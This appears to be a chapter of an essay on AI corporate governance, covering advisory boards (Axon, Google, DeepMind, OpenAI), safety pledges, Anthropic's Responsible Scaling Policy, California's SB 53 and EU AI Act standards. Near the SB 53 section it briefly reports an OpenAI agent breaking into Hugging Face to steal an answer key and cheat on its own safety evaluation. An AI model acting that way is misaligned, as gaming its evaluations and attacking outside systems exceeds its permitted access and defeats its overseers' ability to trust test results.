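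In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about Project ION, a plan to put a Taser on a drone for police to use when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board considered the plan for more than a year, and in May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 to recommend against even a limited pilot. Members feared that police would misuse the drones and use force more often, especially in communities they already policed heavily. They also drafted safeguards because they knew Axon might go ahead anyway. According to a later summary by the Policing Project, Axon should never release a drone with an autonomous weapon, officers should have to try de-escalation, and police agencies should need authorisation from their legislators before using the system.

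The board was starting a public report on this when a gunman attacked Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than ten days later, CEO Rick Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Axon would install them in schools and other public places and surround likely targets with cameras streaming live video. The board had never examined this use, and for years it had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance.

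In *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, Balsamo (2022) reports that Smith explained he was "catastrophically disappointed" that police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman, and that he thought the public should discuss the drone as a way to save lives. Friedman replied that, by Axon's own best estimate, nothing would be ready for a couple of years, so no emergency justified skipping the board.

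Much of this handoff worked, because the members gave Axon a clear recommendation, with reasons and fallback conditions, before the announcement. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. But the board couldn't stop the announcement, and Smith faced no penalty for ignoring the principles unless the members imposed one themselves.

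Nine of them resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but could not accept this. Axon paused the project the same day. Smith credited the public discussion over the previous few days and regretted that the members had left before the company could hear and address their technical questions. Critics outside the board had also put pressure on Axon, so the resignations may not have been the only cause, but the timing suggests that they mattered a great deal.

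Accounts differ on the board's size. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives 13 members, while The Markup and the former members' later report give 12. Schuett and colleagues give 11, a figure from the board's 2019 report, but 12 people voted in May 2022. A thirteenth member who didn't vote would reconcile the counts of 12 and 13.

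Axon never renounced the drone. In April 2023 it still described robots with "less-lethal" weapons as an opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots. When a shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon give up the project, Axon answered that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analysed. Axon didn't share the analysis when The Markup asked about it, but a board with a right to see documents could have checked the figure.

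In September 2022, Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which an Axon executive vice president leads. The council looks at a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. In 2023, The Markup could not find the council's operating principles or any of its reports on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon has since published a year-end report for 2023.

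The success of 2019 was temporary. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition. As many as 50 officers wore the cameras, and the force had flagged 6,341 people, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. Smith called the trial early-stage field research, not a product launch. In an Associated Press story carried by the Daily Herald, Friedman objected that Axon was proceeding without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. The board had objected in 2019 that the technology was not yet reliable, so better technology might have satisfied it. But most of the people who set that condition had left, and they could no longer examine whether Axon had met it.

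### Google's council of 2019

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days, whereas Axon's board had four years to earn some influence. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the council on 26 March. Google chose all eight members, including a philosopher, a behavioural economist, a former US diplomat and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year to consider hard questions under Google's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

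The economist, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter demanding that Google remove Kay Coles James, the Heritage Foundation's president, from the council over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it couldn't function as intended "in the current environment".

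If Google had consulted its staff or used a formation committee, it might have learned of the objections before it published the council members' names. That might not have produced agreement, because Google wanted members with diverse perspectives, and a council without any conservatives would have drawn complaints from other people.

The council was less likely to survive the dispute because its mandate was vague. Google gave the members topics to consider, but announced no decision on which it would have to consult them. Neither James's defenders nor her critics could point to what she would decide, so they argued about who she was. If the council had had a defined task, such as reviewing every proposed sale of face recognition, critics could at least have asked whether each member was fit to do it.

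### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, gave outside reviewers much better access than Google had promised its council. In 2016 it set up a panel to scrutinise its health-care division, which worked with British National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel* dates the panel to June, while DeepMind gives February. The reviewers met four times a year and examined data-sharing agreements, privacy, security and products. They could ask any question and reach their own conclusions, and the company had agreed that they would publish an annual report.

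Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, praised DeepMind's arrangement with its reviewers in comments collected by the Science Media Centre. The reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreements, had "unfettered access" and controlled their own budget. In 2017, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote the foreword to their first report before reading it.

In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers questioned DeepMind's business model and its relationship with Alphabet, and raised the risk that it could become a monopoly, according to Lovett's *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*. They had reason for concern. The year before, the UK's privacy regulator had found that a hospital illegally transferred millions of patient records to DeepMind, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit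 Model, Panel Says* (2018). DeepMind publicly thanked the reviewers for their "robust challenges".

Five months later, it was announced that Streams, DeepMind's alerting app for hospitals, would move to Google Health UK with its team. Royal Free London, DeepMind's NHS partner, said the move would let the app grow and support more doctors. Whatever its merits for patients, the move tied the app more closely to Google soon after the reviewers had raised concerns about the parent company. DeepMind had given them the right to examine its own work, but no vote on Alphabet's structure. Such rights last only as long as the division that granted them, unless the new owner agrees to take them on.

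### OpenAI's council on well-being

On 14 October 2025, six months after releasing and withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI introduced a council of psychologists, psychiatrists and other researchers. The members would meet regularly to discuss how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. Some had already advised informally on parental controls, and their comments had shaped the wording of messages to parents whose teenager might be in distress. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

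Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, CEO Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode", and the members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the mode. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council it intended to proceed anyway.

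The engineers' measurements supported the ethical advisers' warning about minors. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could let 12 million of them into erotic chats. This agreement between advisers and engineers makes the decision to continue harder to explain as a misunderstanding between departments.

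OpenAI postponed the launch in early March and shelved the plan indefinitely later that month. The council may have contributed, and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those who pushed back. But they had objected in January, two months before the first indefinite delay, and other people had more leverage. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that employees questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and that investors thought the risk to its reputation outweighed the commercial benefit. The company was also dropping side projects, and closed its Sora video app the same week. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any product decision.

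OpenAI continues to use outside advisers. In September 2026, after an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics, the company introduced an independent group to guide how it reviews and communicates such results (*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*).

### Whether advice is enough

| Board | Access | Duty to consult | Publication | Power to block | How it ended |
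|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's AI Ethics Board (2018–2022) | Saw some products in development | Yes, in its operating principles; Axon bypassed it | Three reports, then one by former members | None | Nine members resigned; Axon set up a new council |
| Google's advisory council (2019) | Not specified | None announced | Google planned a summary | None | Google cancelled it after nine days |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers (from 2016) | Full, without non-disclosure agreements | Four review meetings a year | Annual reports | None announced | The Streams app and its team moved to Google Health |
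| OpenAI's well-being council (from 2025) | Company briefings | Regular meetings, but no stated duty before a launch | None promised; a newspaper revealed its advice | None | No end announced |

Axon's first board is the best evidence that advice can work. Axon gave up a feature its customers wanted after a year of discussion with people who knew the subject and had no stake in selling it. Members also learned what the police supplier was "thinking about producing in the future", according to their resignation statement, and could tell legislators and the public. Axon might well have refused to set up the board if members had demanded a veto in 2018.

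A board that publishes its findings can be a forum in Bovens's sense even without formal powers, because publication makes its advice harder to ignore. The Axon members and DeepMind's reviewers could publish. The unanimous objection of OpenAI's advisers became public only through a leak, so for weeks the company could ignore it without the public knowing. But DeepMind's experience suggests that publication has limits, since its reviewers published their worries about Alphabet and the division's app still went to Google.

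Resignation is a stronger sanction, but members can use it only once, and it works when they are well known and journalists are paying attention. The nine who resigned from Axon's ethics board also lost their early view of its products. A more accommodating group took over, at least on paper, and the company could continue with the drone more quietly.

Critics usually say that advisory boards lend a company credibility without giving anyone control over it. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for the similar practice of treating ethics principles mainly as public relations. OpenAI's announcement gave each adviser's credentials, and a parent reading it could reasonably have assumed that those experts had some say over erotica. In another post on the council, OpenAI wrote that it "remains accountable for the choices we make", but it did not name anyone it had to answer to for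 overruling its advisers. A board can also do harm inside the company if other teams test less carefully because they expect the advisers to catch mistakes.

None of this proves bad faith. Axon consulted its board on the drone for over a year, which suggests that the board was not just for show. A company may sincerely want advice and still abandon it when a product becomes urgent or the CEO is convinced of it. The result for outsiders is much the same either way, so a company's motives matter less than its binding commitments.

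Giving every board a veto would create other problems. Four of the 12 Axon ethics board members who voted supported the pilot, and they may have been right that using a Taser-armed drone was better than shooting someone. Part-time experts who meet twice a year may misjudge a complicated product, and they would need oversight themselves. As a compromise, Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the company's directors override the ethics board, but only with the same majority the board reached. Under that rule, Axon's directors would have needed a two-thirds vote to run the pilot against the board's advice, and Smith could not have done so alone.

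Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because companies can easily set ethics aside for profit. His former colleagues had applied the same idea in their safeguards for the drone, as they wanted elected legislators to approve it before a police department could use it.

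## Principles and pledges that no one enforces

Axon's CEO announced the Taser drone without consulting the ethics board, although the board's operating principles required him to. Many AI companies have made similar promises to the public. Staff can cite these promises when they object to a product. But the company can usually rewrite them, and people who relied on them may learn of the change from the news.

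### What a promise needs before it binds

If the maker of the medicine chatbot publishes the pledge "We put children's safety first," nobody can show that the company has broken it, because executives can describe almost any launch as safe for children. The company could clearly break a more exact promise, such as "We will not release a version that exceeds the safe dose for a child in any of our 500 test questions."

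Someone also has to check the result, preferably someone other than the product manager who wants to launch. If the chatbot fails, there has to be a consequence, such as a blocked launch or a fine. And the company must not be free to rewrite the pledge whenever it likes. The chatbot in the earlier example gave an unsafe dose in 12 of its 500 answers, or 2.4%. If the company could change "any" to "more than 3%" the evening before the launch, it could truthfully say it had kept its pledge.

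Companies should be able to revise their safety promises, since these go out of date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote its first safety policy in 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. They can now run code, use computers and carry out long tasks. The useful questions are who must agree to a change, how much notice the public gets, and whether the new wording applies to a product the company is already testing.

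### A code of ethics without enforcement

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code changes people's decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half heard only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others saw a short version of the ACM code, with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions in each of 11 situations, most based on questions programmers had posted online.

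Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' decisions in any situation. In one situation, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code agreed to write software that evaded a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and participants faced no consequences for their answers on the questionnaire. The comparison group had also heard about ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one, and people at a company with no standards might have done worse. Studies in other fields have had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

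None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, but some of the others had. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind. It does fit the idea that people take a rule more seriously when they know what breaking it cost someone else, which for Volkswagen was about $30 billion by then.

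### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find faults, protect the models from theft, share information about risks, and report their systems' capabilities and limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies.

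The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording, since the White House had not explained what would count as, for example, "advancing privacy".

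OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, where eleven scored zero. The abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17% and the results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.

Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Staff at other companies may have had that authority, but outsiders had no way to know. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

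A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. High scores are also weak evidence of results. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, before Reuters exposed its chatbot rules.

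The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments, so no official was responsible for asking Apple about its 26 missing points. The administration that had collected the commitments left office in January 2025, and its successor rescinded an executive order on AI. The new administration did not cancel the commitments but showed little interest in them.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

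Google's 2018 AI principles included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". The company ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It also ruled out weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them, as Data Center Dynamics reported.

On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) compared the new page with screenshots of the earlier version. According to the Jersey Evening Post (2025), Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

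Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. Fortune (2025) reported that they described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. They also wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together.

These reasons apply mainly to weapons. Someone who wants democracies to stay ahead of their rivals may well want Google to help arm them, but it is much harder to see why that person would want Google to drop its promise about surveillance that violates international norms.

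The old wording was also easier to test. A journalist could ask whether Google had sold a weapon, although "principal purpose" left room to argue about products such as image-recognition software that an army uses to choose targets. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company's oversight of such a sale was "appropriate".

Senator Markey's office published a letter to Google criticising the announcement for barely mentioning the change and for using vague language about pursuing AI responsibly. Google's defenders can fairly reply that dropping a pledge is more honest than keeping it on a website while negotiating arms contracts. But no one outside the company's leadership had a say in the decision, including engineers who had joined because of the 2018 list.

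### Anthropic rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was much closer to a binding rule. It was the first safety framework of its kind when the company published it in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance and listed the safeguards each would require. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make and use a biological weapon. If staff could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided with the CEO whether the safeguards were good enough. The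 officer also received anonymous reports of violations and had to tell the board about serious ones.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version, which it has since revised four times. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
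| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To carry out Anthropic's own safety plans whatever rivals do, and to recommend stronger measures to the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | Temporary measures, or withdrawal of the model; a pause in training comparable models until security is in place | A delay if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all its rivals can make a strong case for safety; in other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause |
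| Security against state-backed thieves | Required, at minimum, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic promises research towards it |
| Reports on risk | Summaries when a model is released | A full report every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
| Who approves changes | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body | The same |

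Anthropic (2026) said that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly. It could not meet some of the higher requirements alone, and cited a report by the RAND research institute that rated the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

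The underlying argument was that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Semafor reported that the CEOs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

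Critics and defenders disagree about how firm the old promise was. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk for the world. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle, but add that many people took the pause to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed the company had broken its commitments.

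The footnote makes the change less abrupt, but Anthropic's default has still changed. It used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and raises them if it has good evidence about its rivals, and it admits it will often lack that evidence. For example, the delay for a clear leader applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably capable model, and AI companies seldom reveal what they are about to build.

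Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy and then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised to explain its decisions in more detail than other companies do. Still, they wrote that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report in which a company admits to a high risk and then justifies a release will not cause the same alarm. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

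Anthropic's amendments to its own commitments, which it logs publicly (Anthropic, 2026), help to explain why some people wanted a stronger check on such changes. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter security standard, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that this was increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later it removed the entry-level threshold and kept a higher one.

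Anthropic published a reason for each change, and any of those reasons may have been right. A three-day delay is trivial, and the company disclosed its doubts in its published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But each time, Anthropic relaxed a rule that had just begun to constrain it or was about to, and its own leadership judged whether the reason was good enough. The board had to consult the Trust but did not need its consent. Anthropic has since required the Trust's approval for the outside reviewers of risk reports, and for the report itself when the company justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers create. Requiring the Trust's approval for changes to the policy as well would close the remaining gap.

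### Contracts and consumer-protection law

A company's promise has more force when someone else can sue over it, and the simplest way to arrange this is a contract. A hospital that buys the medicine chatbot could require a maximum error rate and notice before any update, and stop paying if the maker broke either term. The hospital has the money and medical staff to check. But the parents of a child who receives a wrong dose are not party to the contract and may not know it exists, and the hospital and the company can agree to remove these terms.

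A powerful customer can push a company to promise less. According to Enterprise AI World, Anthropic rolled back its safety pledge amid threats from the US Department of Defense. Anthropic gave competitive reasons that would have existed without the threats, and its explanation did not mention the department. The timing alone can't show that the threats influenced the change.

Consumer-protection law covers people who never signed anything. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers. If the chatbot's maker falsely advertises that a paediatrician reviews every update, officials can pursue the company for that statement. A vague claim such as "We care about children" is much harder to pursue.

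State attorneys general turned to these laws after the Hugging Face break-in. In a joint letter of 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), they described a several-day attack in which an OpenAI agent tried to steal an answer key to cheat on its own safety evaluation. They asserted that OpenAI's actions might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

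The letter puts pressure on OpenAI but is far from a judgment against it. Consumer law also fits the incident awkwardly, because the agents attacked another company during an internal test. The attorneys general would have a stronger case if OpenAI had told customers something false about how it contained such tests.

Laws against deception also do not stop a company from openly abandoning a pledge. After Google deleted its list, customers could no longer claim to have relied on it for later purchases. These laws may also lead a cautious lawyer to advise a company to publish fewer promises.

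### California's duty to follow a framework

Legislators can remove that option by requiring companies to make promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make misleading statements about whether they have done so. It also covers incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The law concerns catastrophic risks, which *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before.

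The law faced a test within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework. By the group's reading, a High rating required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the launch.

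OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, it said it had intended to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

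The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the launch. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If OpenAI broke the law, it could face millions of dollars in fines.

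OpenAI's reading is possible, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But the company was interpreting its own sentence, based on a test it admitted was indirect, for a product it wanted to sell. Before SB 53, the dispute would have gone no further. The law let the Midas Project complain to a public official who can impose consequences.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

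The Midas Project could bring its complaint only because OpenAI had written something fairly specific. A company that promised "appropriate safeguards for dangerous models" would be much harder to accuse. SB 53 holds each developer to its own framework, so the developer with the strictest framework takes the greatest legal risk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires developers to adopt a voluntary plan of their choice, be honest about it and change it as needed.

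Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in voluntary documents that the law does not cover. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It wrote that the law would stop companies from abandoning transparency practices "quietly". About two months later, it openly removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy and gave a long explanation.

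Vague wording gives a company limited protection. SB 53 also forbids false statements, which a vague framework can still contain, and a developer must describe its approach in enough detail to publish a framework at all. Companies can also have honest reasons for flexible wording. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed so often, and a law that froze the 2023 tests would have made its checks worse.

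In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear clause against the party that drafted it. The same approach would give AI companies a reason to write clearly, but judges may hesitate to fine a company for breaking a rule that reasonable people read in two ways.

Legislators could instead demand clearer frameworks. Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done, for instance after six months. For a risk like autonomous hacking, a company could name the test, the passing score and the person who decides. Anthropic's trouble with biological risks suggests that this won't always work, because a model may pass every available test without anyone knowing how dangerous it is.

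Even then, a law could require developers to publish their interpretation of any disputed clause before they begin testing a model. They could still revise their frameworks as often as they liked, but the changes would apply only to later models. OpenAI published its reading of the disputed clause in the safety report that accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, which would have been too late under such a law.

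## Laws that depend on standards not yet written

California lets each AI developer write its own safety framework and then holds the developer to it. In the European Union's AI Act, legislators instead wrote the requirements themselves, in general terms, and left the technical details to two private standards organisations. Those organisations missed their deadlines. In July 2026 legislators postponed the duties that depended on the standards, by 16 months for some systems and a year for others.

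The postponed duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who may borrow money. The second is AI that protects people's safety in products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside check. The medicine chatbot would fall into the second group if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside check.

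### From a general requirement to a technical standard

The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements", and standards bodies write harmonised standards, technical documents that spell out how to meet them. For AI, the process runs as follows:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees for general and for electrical products. The request lists the legal requirements that the standards must cover.
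2. Experts in a joint committee called JTC 21 write the drafts. They come from industry, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend and comment but do not draft or vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC open each draft to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. Their national members then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard accurately reflects the law.
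5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
6. From then on, a company that follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity. Regulators must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A company can comply with the law in another way, but it then has to convince the regulator that it has done so.

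A missing standard can also force some manufacturers to pay for an outside assessment. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer skip this assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the manufacturer of a high-risk product may do so only if it has also applied standards, or substitutes written by the European Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements.

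### What an engineer cannot know yet

Article 14 of the Act sets general requirements for human oversight that leave much open. Companies must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware that they may trust it too readily, and override or stop it.

Suppose the maker of the medicine chatbot employs nurses to approve every dose before a parent sees it. To test the screen she is designing for them, an engineer hides 20 wrong doses among a day's answers, and a nurse catches 15. Article 14 doesn't specify whether catching 75% is effective oversight, whether hiding wrong doses is an acceptable test, how long a nurse needs for each answer, or whether approving 400 answers in a shift counts as oversight.

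The engineer also has to decide now which records to keep. If she logs only the approvals and a later standard requires the time spent on each answer, she can't reconstruct those times and may have to repeat the trial. Even if she chooses a sensible method and writes down her reasons, a regulator may reject the method after the product has been on sale for a year.

A finished standard may not give the engineer a pass mark either. Its drafters could describe how to run the test but let the company decide what result is acceptable, since a missed overdose is much worse than a missed error in a list of job applicants. She would still know which test a regulator will recognise. Lechterman's point that accountability cannot supply its own standards applies here, because a regulator who wants to hold the company to Article 14 has the same problem as the engineer.

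### Two missed deadlines and a new start date

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025). The final text of the Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, so the experts began with a draft that legislators were still changing and had about nine months to work from the final version.

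CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and gave them until August, which they also missed. The delay can't have surprised the Commission, since about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts that February.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of its already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the members would skip the formal vote. The organisations hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

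On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems. They would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept those two dates but removed the link to the Commission's confirmation.

The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, whether or not the standards exist. Fixed dates make planning easier for companies. They also stop the organisations that were late from delaying the law further, though legislators could postpone the duties again.

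The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties for the listed uses would have begun. The duties for AI in regulated products had been due to begin a year after that. Legislators said they passed it because the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the system of assessors that would check companies' work. Finished standards alone would not have made the August 2026 date workable, because in some countries a company might have had no authority to answer to.

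A postponement also changes which systems the duties cover. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if the company significantly changes its design after the start date. A bank's credit-scoring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay in use indefinitely without meeting the requirements, unless its design changes significantly. Manufacturers can also keep selling new units of an old model. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

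The Commission's request had several features of a good handoff. It specified the task, the recipients and the date, and it required CEN and CENELEC to report on progress every six months, but they faced no consequences for being late. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms, an unanswered alarm should lead to a pause. In Europe, the late standards led to a postponement of the legal requirements, which suits companies that would rather not comply yet. Companies also supply many of the experts who draft the standards. That doesn't mean anyone delayed a draft on purpose, but the people with the most influence over the timetable had little to lose by missing it.

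### The first standard, and the nine missing subjects

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2026), and a formal vote on it closed the following June. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

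A quality management system is a company's written procedures for controlling its own work. Under the AI Act it covers, among other things, how staff test a product, handle data and report serious incidents, and which managers are responsible for what. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a wider set of standards and applicable to providers of AI systems in any sector.

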